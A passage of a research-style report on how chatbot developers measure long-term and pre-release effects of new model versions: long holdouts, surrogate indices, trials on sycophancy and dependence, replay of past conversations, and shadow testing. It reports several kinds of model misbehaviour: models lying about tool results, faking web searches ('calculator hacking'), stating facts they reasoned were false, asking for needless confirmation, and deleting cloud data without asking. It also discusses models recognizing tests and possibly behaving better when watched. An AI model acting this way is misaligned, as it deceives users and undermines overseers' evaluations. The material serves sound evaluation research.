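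These examples come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), for which 26 experts from online platforms and universities pooled what their companies had learned. The experts agreed that the size of an effect often changes over time but its direction rarely does. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

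Reversals do happen, and several of the known cases involve the quality of what users see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals, such as the one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group | After a month, more activity on most measures | After two years, less activity |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time higher than in the holdout group |
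| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |

In one experiment, Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, which a short test could mistake for engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

Netflix's 95% figure is reassuring about ordinary product changes but less so about a new chatbot model, which changes the quality of every reply and so resembles the changes whose effects have reversed. Two months may also be too short to detect a reversal, since Facebook's showed up at two years. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, because companies run few long experiments and tend to stop them early when the effects are very large.

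### How Google measured ad blindness

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how the ads people see in Google's search results change their willingness to click on later ones. Users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the team calls ads blindness, while users who see good ads become more willing to click.

Running an ordinary A/B test for several months didn't isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of an ad change on clicks varies with the season and with other system updates. Even small variations can be larger than the learning, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for them with statistical models.

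The team solved the problem by adding a "post-period", in which both groups see the same ads after months of seeing different ones. Any remaining difference must come from what the users learned, because nothing else now separates the groups. The drawback is that the team can measure this learning only after the treatment ends.

To watch the learning as it happened, Google added another group that got the new ads for a single day. It drew this group afresh every day from people who otherwise saw the old ads. On day $t$, the one-day group and the long-term group both see the new ads, but only the long-term group has had time to learn from them. The learned effect so far is

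$$L(t) = \text{click rate}_t(\text{long-term group}) - \text{click rate}_t(\text{one-day group})$$

Seasonal changes and system updates affect both click rates on the same day, so they largely cancel out.

Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each study usually lasted about three months. In every case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new stable level, roughly along the curve

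$$L(t) \approx L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$$

where $L_\infty$ is the final learned effect and $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. The same $\lambda$ fitted all ten changes reasonably well. A developer who knows $\lambda$ can estimate the final effect from an earlier reading.

The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, concluded that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove their learning. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which had good results for both users and the business. A short test might have favored showing more ads.

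The evidence is strong for the kinds of change Google tested, because it came from random assignment and the effects varied predictably with ad quality. But each three-month study added only one data point to the team's predictive model, and the effects of changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict.

A chatbot developer could use a post-period to look for dependence. It would give one group a warmer version for three months, then move both groups to the same version and see whether the first group still used the chatbot more often. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, however, the groups won't get identical treatment even then, because the shared version would draw on memories of different conversations.

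### Why long holdouts are rare for AI models

Tribbia (2026), a Google researcher, writes in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that companies selling AI to businesses often can't keep a control group on an old model. The old model costs money to maintain and uses computing capacity that the developer could use for the new one, and customers end up with different products under the same name. The paper proposes an observational method for cases without a holdout. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms in general save long holdouts for their most important changes, partly because a holdout denies some users a better product.

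Users may also notice which model they have and switch. When GPT-5 launched, many wanted GPT-4o back, and people in a holdout group who want the newest model can open a second account or go to a competitor. Because those who switch differ from those who stay, the developer has to compare users by the group they were assigned to, not the model they used. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the measured effect. If 20% of the holdout group gets the new version anyway and 10% of the other group goes back to the old one, the groups' use of the new version differs by 70 percentage points instead of 100. An effect that is the same for everyone would look 30% smaller, and detecting it would take about twice as many users.

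If the developer finds that the old model encourages delusions, leaving it unrepaired keeps the comparison intact but exposes the holdout group to a known danger, which raises ethical questions. Repairing it changes the version that the holdout was meant to preserve. The new model will usually change too. After six months, the developer may be comparing the old model with a series of four or five successors, and can't tell from the holdout which of them caused a difference.

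### Surrogate measures

A company that can't wait six months can try to predict the long-run outcome from a surrogate, a short-run measure that stands in for it. In AIDS treatment, for example, the amount of virus in a patient's blood changes long before doctors know whether the treatment prevents death. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) used five measures of how people search as surrogates, including how many searches they made and how many results they clicked.

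A surrogate index combines one or more such measures into a prediction. From past users, the analyst estimates $h(s)$, the average long-run outcome $Y$ among people whose short-run measure $S$ was $s$. The predicted effect of the new version is then

$$E[h(S) \mid \text{new version}] - E[h(S) \mid \text{old version}]$$

In an invented example, 80% of people who used a chatbot on at least five days in their first week still subscribe six months later, compared with 40% of everyone else. A new version raises the share of five-day users from 30% to 35%. The index predicts that subscriptions at six months will rise from 52% to 54%.

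The prediction is right only under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, requires the long-run outcome to be independent of the treatment once the short-run outcomes are known, according to *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023). In the example, two people who both used the chatbot on five days must have the same chance of still subscribing, whichever version they had. The second, comparability, requires the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes to be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that this may fail when the data vary greatly.

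Both conditions are easy to break. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that sends users a notification every seven days because it knows that use at day 7 predicts use at day 60. The notification raises use at day 7 but may not change use at day 60. A chatbot that ended every reply with a question could raise first-week use in the same way. A permanent change of model also keeps affecting people after a short test ends, and first-week measures can't capture those later effects.

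Past data can also mislead because people with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, even if using it more this week doesn't cause them to use it more next year. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, predictions from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn surrogates from past long-term experiments, but an index with ten components needs at least ten such experiments, and few companies have enough.

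They also found that elaborate indices often predict a long-term outcome little better than the short-run version of that outcome does. For example, an index may predict daily use in six months little better than this week's daily use does. The short-run version works well enough when a company cares about use, but it helps less with a user's wellbeing, which conversation logs don't record directly even in the short run.

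### When approval rises and welfare falls

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* how users' approval can fail as a surrogate. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot for the study. All three chatbots ran on the same GPT-4o model but had different instructions and processing steps, so each was a separate version in the sense used here. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

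People with the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations, felt better understood, and found the advice more helpful than people with the neutral one. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to continue with. A developer who judged versions by ratings or preferences would have launched the sycophantic one.

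Yet by the end of the three-week trial, people given the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their contact with other people than those given the neutral version. They averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for the neutral group, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. This breaks the surrogacy condition, because people's ratings of the chatbot don't capture all of the version's effects on their social lives.

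The evidence for harm is modest. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. The sycophantic version had no significant effect on the time people spent with others, on how well understood they felt by others, or on intellectual humility. With about 340 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, and a significant result so close to that limit tends to exaggerate the true effect. The researchers also chose conversation topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, which made the study more likely to find harm.

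A better surrogate may be the gap between how well people feel understood by the chatbot and by the people in their lives. The sycophantic version narrowed this gap, and this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But a developer would have to survey users to measure the gap, and it would still leave more than half of the effect unexplained. The researchers also didn't assign the gap at random, so the 41% may partly reflect other differences between people.

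### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way people talk to ChatGPT affects their loneliness and dependence on it. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, recruited US adults who agreed to have their conversations collected, and paid them $100 for completing the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

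The differences between groups were small. Compared with text, the neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about 0.05 standard deviations. The engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about 0.15 standard deviations. People assigned to personal topics ended the month 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

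These estimates compare people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. But the type of chatbot changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice, and people who talked longer were more dependent at the end. If longer use causes dependence, these estimates leave out the harm the engaging voice does by getting people to talk longer, and its total effect on dependence may be less favorable than −0.11.

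The link between the heaviest use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, even though the researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start. Someone whose life got worse during the month might both talk to the chatbot more and become lonelier. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

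Dropout is a more serious weakness. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) completed the study. The rules also excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode. The assigned version can influence all of these behaviors.

Dropout on this scale could create a false effect. Suppose two versions each have 1,000 users and make 100 of them dependent. On the first version, 40% of users finish whether or not they are dependent, so 40 of the 400 finishers are dependent, or 10%. On the second, dependent users find the daily survey upsetting and only 20% of them finish, while the others still finish at 40%, so 20 of the 380 finishers are dependent, or 5.3%. The second version would appear to nearly halve dependence, even though both versions made the same number of users dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is stronger on this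 point, since 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the versions.

### The eight-week persuasion trial

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested for one harm, covert persuasion, in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

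Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the covert effect could well be zero and is very unlikely to be as large as the effect of the open conversation.

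Longer exposure therefore doesn't always mean a larger effect. The researchers conclude that survey experiments, which put people straight into a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users to have such conversations. The trial measured the effect of being assigned to the covert chatbot, so the result depends on how often people happened to discuss the policy. Someone who discussed it every day might have changed their mind more. Similarly, when a new model version is tested, a flaw that does a lot of damage in staged conversations may do little in ordinary use if the situations that trigger it are rare.

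### What recruited trials gain and lose

Recruited participants can consent to a specific experiment and report how lonely or satisfied they are, information that the logs of a live holdout group don't contain. A recruited trial can also include people who use no chatbot.

Longer randomized trials can measure small average changes in mood or opinion, but they are far too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000. If none of the 981 people who completed the MIT and OpenAI trial had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 330 over four weeks.

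Recruited participants also use the chatbot less naturally. The MIT and OpenAI participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose from a list of 16 topics, and the chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended. Velez and colleagues came closest to ordinary use because they let the policy come up on its own.

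None of the three trials compared a company's new release with the model it replaced. A developer could do that by inviting its users to volunteer, randomly assigning them to the old or new version in their usual accounts, and surveying them for three months. Detecting an average change of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness would take about 1,570 people per group at the end, or about 1,900 per group at the start if 16% dropped out. A company with a billion users could easily recruit that many. The volunteers would know they were in a study, though, and the people most dependent on a chatbot might be the least willing to risk being assigned a different one.

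## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Unlike the experiments described so far, which all involve some exposure, even if only to a 1% canary or a group of paid volunteers, a replay test doesn't expose anyone to the new version. The developer takes conversations that people had with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply.

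Because both models respond to the same messages, the comparison gains statistical power if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 replayed conversations and the new one in 130. If these counts came from two separate groups of users, the gap would be only 2.0 standard errors. But if both models misbehave in 90 of the same conversations, then the new model alone misbehaves in 40 and the old model alone in 10. Comparing those 50 conversations gives a gap of 4.2 standard errors.

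What a replay estimates is narrower than the effect of a release. Let $h$ be the text of a conversation up to a user's message, $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ the share of conversations with that text while the old model is in use, and $q_{\text{new}}(h)$ the probability that the new model's next reply misbehaves. A replay estimates the first of these two sums, and the developer wants to know the second:

$$\sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\, q_{\text{new}}(h) \qquad\qquad \sum_h D_{\text{new}}(h)\, q_{\text{new}}(h)$$

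A behavior's rate in replayed conversations equals its rate after release if people have the same conversations with the new model as with the old one. They never quite do, because the new model's replies become part of the rest of the conversation, and people may bring different tasks to a more capable model.

### The five steps

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps.

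1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Generate the next reply with the candidate model, in an environment that imitates the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write a grader prompt for each kind, freeze the prompts, and use the graded rates as forecasts.
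5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The graders are frozen because a grader that changed between the forecast and the check would itself create a gap between the two. The fifth step can only happen if the developer releases the model, so a forecast of behavior bad enough to stop the release or send the model back for more training is never checked.

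The team used about 1.3 million conversations from the ChatGPT deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying details. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore give little information about how the models behave in, for example, temporary chats on sensitive subjects.

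GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for the 20 kinds of misbehavior mentioned earlier. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception.

### Predicting the direction of change

The main comparison was with "challenging prompts", real messages that OpenAI collects because earlier models misbehaved on them. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

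The gap between replay and the challenging prompts is partly due to one category, extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change in any of the three releases, but the real rate changed each time. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. This is decent evidence that replay is better, but the sample is small.

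The challenging prompts are the ones that old models failed on, so a new model can do better on them and still do worse on ordinary messages.

### Predicting the rates

Replay also produces a forecast of each rate. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
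| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate tripled and the replay came within 5% of the new rate. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, is the worst of the 20. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted a steep fall, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

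OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across these releases. So if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. Forecasting no change does about as well, since repeating GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a log scale, but much of that is because some behaviors are 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating the old rates.

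The team had registered a formal test of this in advance. It scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed count of $K$ bad replies among $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. Replay scored lower than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that replay is more accurate. A few common behaviors dominate the average. Replay's largest improvement was on lying about tools, but it was worse by about the same amount on fabricated facts and by more on calculator hacking.

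The team reports that it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the replay environment. By then the model was public, but nobody on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing them, the team found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. On the same score, replay beat the challenging prompts with a final p-value of 0.047, but that figure also includes a correction made after the outcomes were known, and the team says the result should not count as confirmation.

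Replay did better on large changes, which matter more. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But a developer can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay before a release, because they don't yet know which rates will change.

### Changed conversations and an unrealistic environment

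A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed or because the replay didn't reproduce the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate of misbehavior when model $A$ writes the next reply in conversations that people had with model $B$, and $r(A)$ for the rate in $A$'s real use. Then

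$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can partly cancel. If the real rate is 30, GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations gives 20, and GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 25, then the factors are 1.25 and 0.67, and the forecast of 25 is only 17% too low.

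The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. The team suspects the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live service, and has since changed this.

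OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report published with the model) that GPT-5.5's replays of its own conversations still had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and that several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI had also changed the replay software so much that it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. Continual improvements to the method can easily prevent this fifth step, which makes the method accountable.

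One remedy is to replay the conversations through both models and compare the results, so that both face the same unrealistic environment. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in only five of those cases. For harassment, one of the misses, the forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 was well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, which suggests a large improvement. But GPT-5.2's rate in replay was 37.6, so the replays showed almost no change. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 compare replay with replay. This removes an error only if the error multiplies both models' rates equally, which may not hold if, for example, the error comes from a tool that one model uses more.

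A replay may also leave out parts of the deployed system. The rates of disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) were measured without the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected real rates to be lower. Removing personal details from the conversations can also distort the result. OpenAI suspected that this step caused some responses to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than for the other.

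The developer may reduce the other error, from changed conversations, by sampling only from the latest weeks, because rates of misbehavior drift even when the model stays the same. New tools, news events and school holidays could still change what people ask after the release.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is hardest when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. The developer usually can't recreate that state. It also can't give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because the model might cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as deleting or leaking real data.

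OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. To test the realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 model the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. That raised the figure to 49.5%.

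The result is good with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but a better judge may detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated endings won 42% of the time in the tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time in the tests for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

One check of replay forecasts against real use was encouraging. OpenAI used replays to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When it then monitored employees' use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

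In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported the largest drop so far. On the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 73 severe actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by Astra, a 53% drop. If the flags are treated as independent counts, the 95% interval is a drop of about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Astra might behave worse in real use, for example if it identified the replay as a test.

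### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Replayed conversations should look less like tests, because real people wrote the user messages.

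Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. The rate was between 98.9% and 100% for traditional evaluations, which included coding benchmarks, math contests and scenarios designed to tempt the model to deceive. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

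GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. In 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays, the model reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, compared with 62% of one set of staged deception tests and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks.

This is strong evidence that replay is more natural than a standard test, but it came from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. A candidate model must continue another model's conversation, and may detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. In the coding replays, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so OpenAI regards the 42.6% win rate as a better guide to whether Astra could tell it was being tested.

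OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. So the suspicions that Astra wrote down don't explain its improvement, but this check can't rule out an effect from suspicions it didn't write down.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5-series models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

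Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at where these forecasts fail. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is enough to tell common failures from rare ones. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most connected with tools and long tasks, such as promising to keep working in the background. This is to be expected with WildChat, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

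Public collections of conversations such as WildChat allow comparisons between companies, which never share their own logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. They warn that a judge from OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may reflect general quality rather than a tendency toward serious misbehavior. Nobody checked the other developers' scores against their real traffic.

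The idea behind replay is older than chatbots. Williams and colleagues build on research into advertising systems that used past records to estimate what a different system would have done. But the evidence that replay works for chatbots comes almost entirely from one company, which tested its own models with its own graders. Other developers do not appear to have published replay forecasts together with the rates they saw after release.

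### One reply at a time

Since no user answers the new model, a replay stops after one reply. OpenAI's early experiments with several simulated turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is reassuring for the 20 tracked behaviors, which graders judge one reply at a time, but it is less informative about harms that build up over a conversation.

A warmer model might lead lonely users to confide in it more, and its worst replies might come 50 messages into conversations that would never have happened with the old model. The logs would contain no such conversations to replay. An effect like this may explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 32.1, although the unrealistic environment could also be responsible.

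The flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have been easier to catch because it was visible in single replies. A replay could probably have revealed it before any user saw the model, if OpenAI had a grader for sycophancy or an audit that noticed it.

Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. If the new version can book flights, a replay won't show how it handles a wrong booking.

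Sample size also limits how rare a behavior replay can detect. Williams and colleagues counted a new kind of misbehavior as detectable if it would almost certainly appear at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. A kind expected to appear 20 times just meets that standard, which means a rate of 0.003% in about 700,000 conversations or 0.01% in 200,000. For behaviors that already have a grader, which don't need ten cases to attract attention, OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

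Even at 0.003%, the lower of the two floors for new kinds of misbehavior, a behavior would produce roughly 700,000 bad replies a week if 1.2 billion people each sent 20 messages a week. The floor also holds only if the audit notices every kind of misbehavior that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit, run after the fact, would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

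### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, a chatbot's developer sends a copy of live requests to the new version, but users never see its replies. The developer can store those replies for grading. Google's engineers use the same method for ordinary software.

Shadow testing should fix some of replay's worst errors. The requests are current, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether last month's conversations resemble today's. The developer can run the new model on the live servers with the real safety filters, without first removing personal details from the text. The model also handles real traffic, so the test can expose slow replies and crashes that a replay would miss.

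Like a replay, though, it can't show how people would react to the new model or what new uses they would find for it, because they see only the old model's replies.

Tools remain a problem too. If the old model and the shadow model both send an email for a user, the recipient gets two. The developer can let the shadow model read live data but has to block or simulate any action that changes something, much as OpenAI does in its coding replays.

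Replay is easier to repeat than a shadow test. A developer can compare every candidate on the same 200,000 conversations, whereas each new shadow test has to wait for fresh traffic. A sensible order is to replay many candidates, shadow-test the best one or two, and then start a canary. It is hard to say how much accuracy the shadow test adds, because developers don't seem to have published shadow-test forecasts for a chatbot alongside the rates they found after release.

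## Before-and-after comparisons when every user gets the new version

Replay happens before a release, and A/B tests and holdout groups work only if some users stay on the old version. A developer that switches everyone on the same day can only compare measurements from before and after the launch, such as the weekly rate of complaints or harmful replies. Anyone who treats the difference as the new version's effect is assuming that the rate would have stayed about the same without the launch.

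### What else changes at a launch

Tribbia lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal demand among the things that change at the same time as the model. Campaigns and news stories bring in new users and bring back former ones. Seasons matter because many users are of student age. Gizmodo reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in a large 2025 study of ChatGPT. A model released in September may get many more homework requests than its predecessor got in August.

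A launch can also change the share of problems that users report. Suppose the old model writes 1,000 harmful replies a week and users report 5% of them, so the developer receives 50 reports. If a news story about the new model prompts users to report 10%, the developer receives 100 reports, even though the new model also writes 1,000 harmful replies a week.

Users also move between models and products. If the old model stays available, people who dislike the new one can switch back and stop complaining about it, so complaints fall over the first few weeks although the new model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that its coding agent Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. If a tenth of ChatGPT conversations were about code, none of those were harmful, and half of them moved to Codex, the harm rate in the remaining conversations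 would rise by about 5%.

### How ChatGPT's users have changed

The mix of people using ChatGPT and the tasks they use it for has changed a lot in a few years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Among users whose first names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

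The mix of users and requests has kept changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users. If a model's safety training works less well in those languages, the overall rate of harmful replies could rise without any new version. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in almost every country in a year, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. It also reports that messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, so launching one feature can change what people ask of the whole product.

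Where new users live may affect prompts more than how much time has passed. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, using a similarity score where values near 0 mean the prompts are very different. Prompts from different periods within about a year averaged 0.54, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. These figures may not apply to a mainstream chatbot, because WildChat's users were unusual and a few heavy users may dominate the prompts from one city.

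Part of an apparent shift can come from a change in measurement. In mid-2025, less than 30% of ChatGPT messages were about work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives a global figure of 37.3%, taken from OpenAI Signals, the company's regularly updated usage data. People may have brought more work to ChatGPT, or OpenAI may have changed how it samples and classifies messages, and we can't tell which from the two figures alone. Similarly, if a developer updates the grader it uses to measure harm rates, a change in those rates may come partly from the new grader.

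### A harm rate that rises because the users changed

In an invented example, a chatbot has 90 million lower-risk users and 10 million higher-risk users, such as people with a history of psychosis. The new version harms each group at the same rate as the old one did. Launch publicity attracts 10 million more higher-risk users.

| Group | Weekly harm per million users, either version | Users before | Cases before | Users after | Cases after |
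|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk | 2 | 90 million | 180 | 90 million | 180 |
| Higher-risk | 20 | 10 million | 200 | 20 million | 400 |
| Everyone | | 100 million | 380 | 110 million | 580 |

The overall rate rises 39%, from 3.8 to 5.3 per million, though nobody is worse off on the new version. The gap is about five standard errors, so it would pass a significance test, and a larger user base would only make the wrong conclusion, that the new version is worse, look more certain.

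A change in the mix of users can also hide a harmful version. If 50 million lower-risk people had joined instead, the overall rate would have fallen from 3.8 to 3.2 per million. A new version that raised the rate in both groups by 15% would then have produced an overall rate of 3.7 per million, which looks like a small improvement.

### New users or changed habits

If newcomers cause most of the change, a developer can exclude it by following only people who were already users before the launch. That won't work if existing users are changing too.

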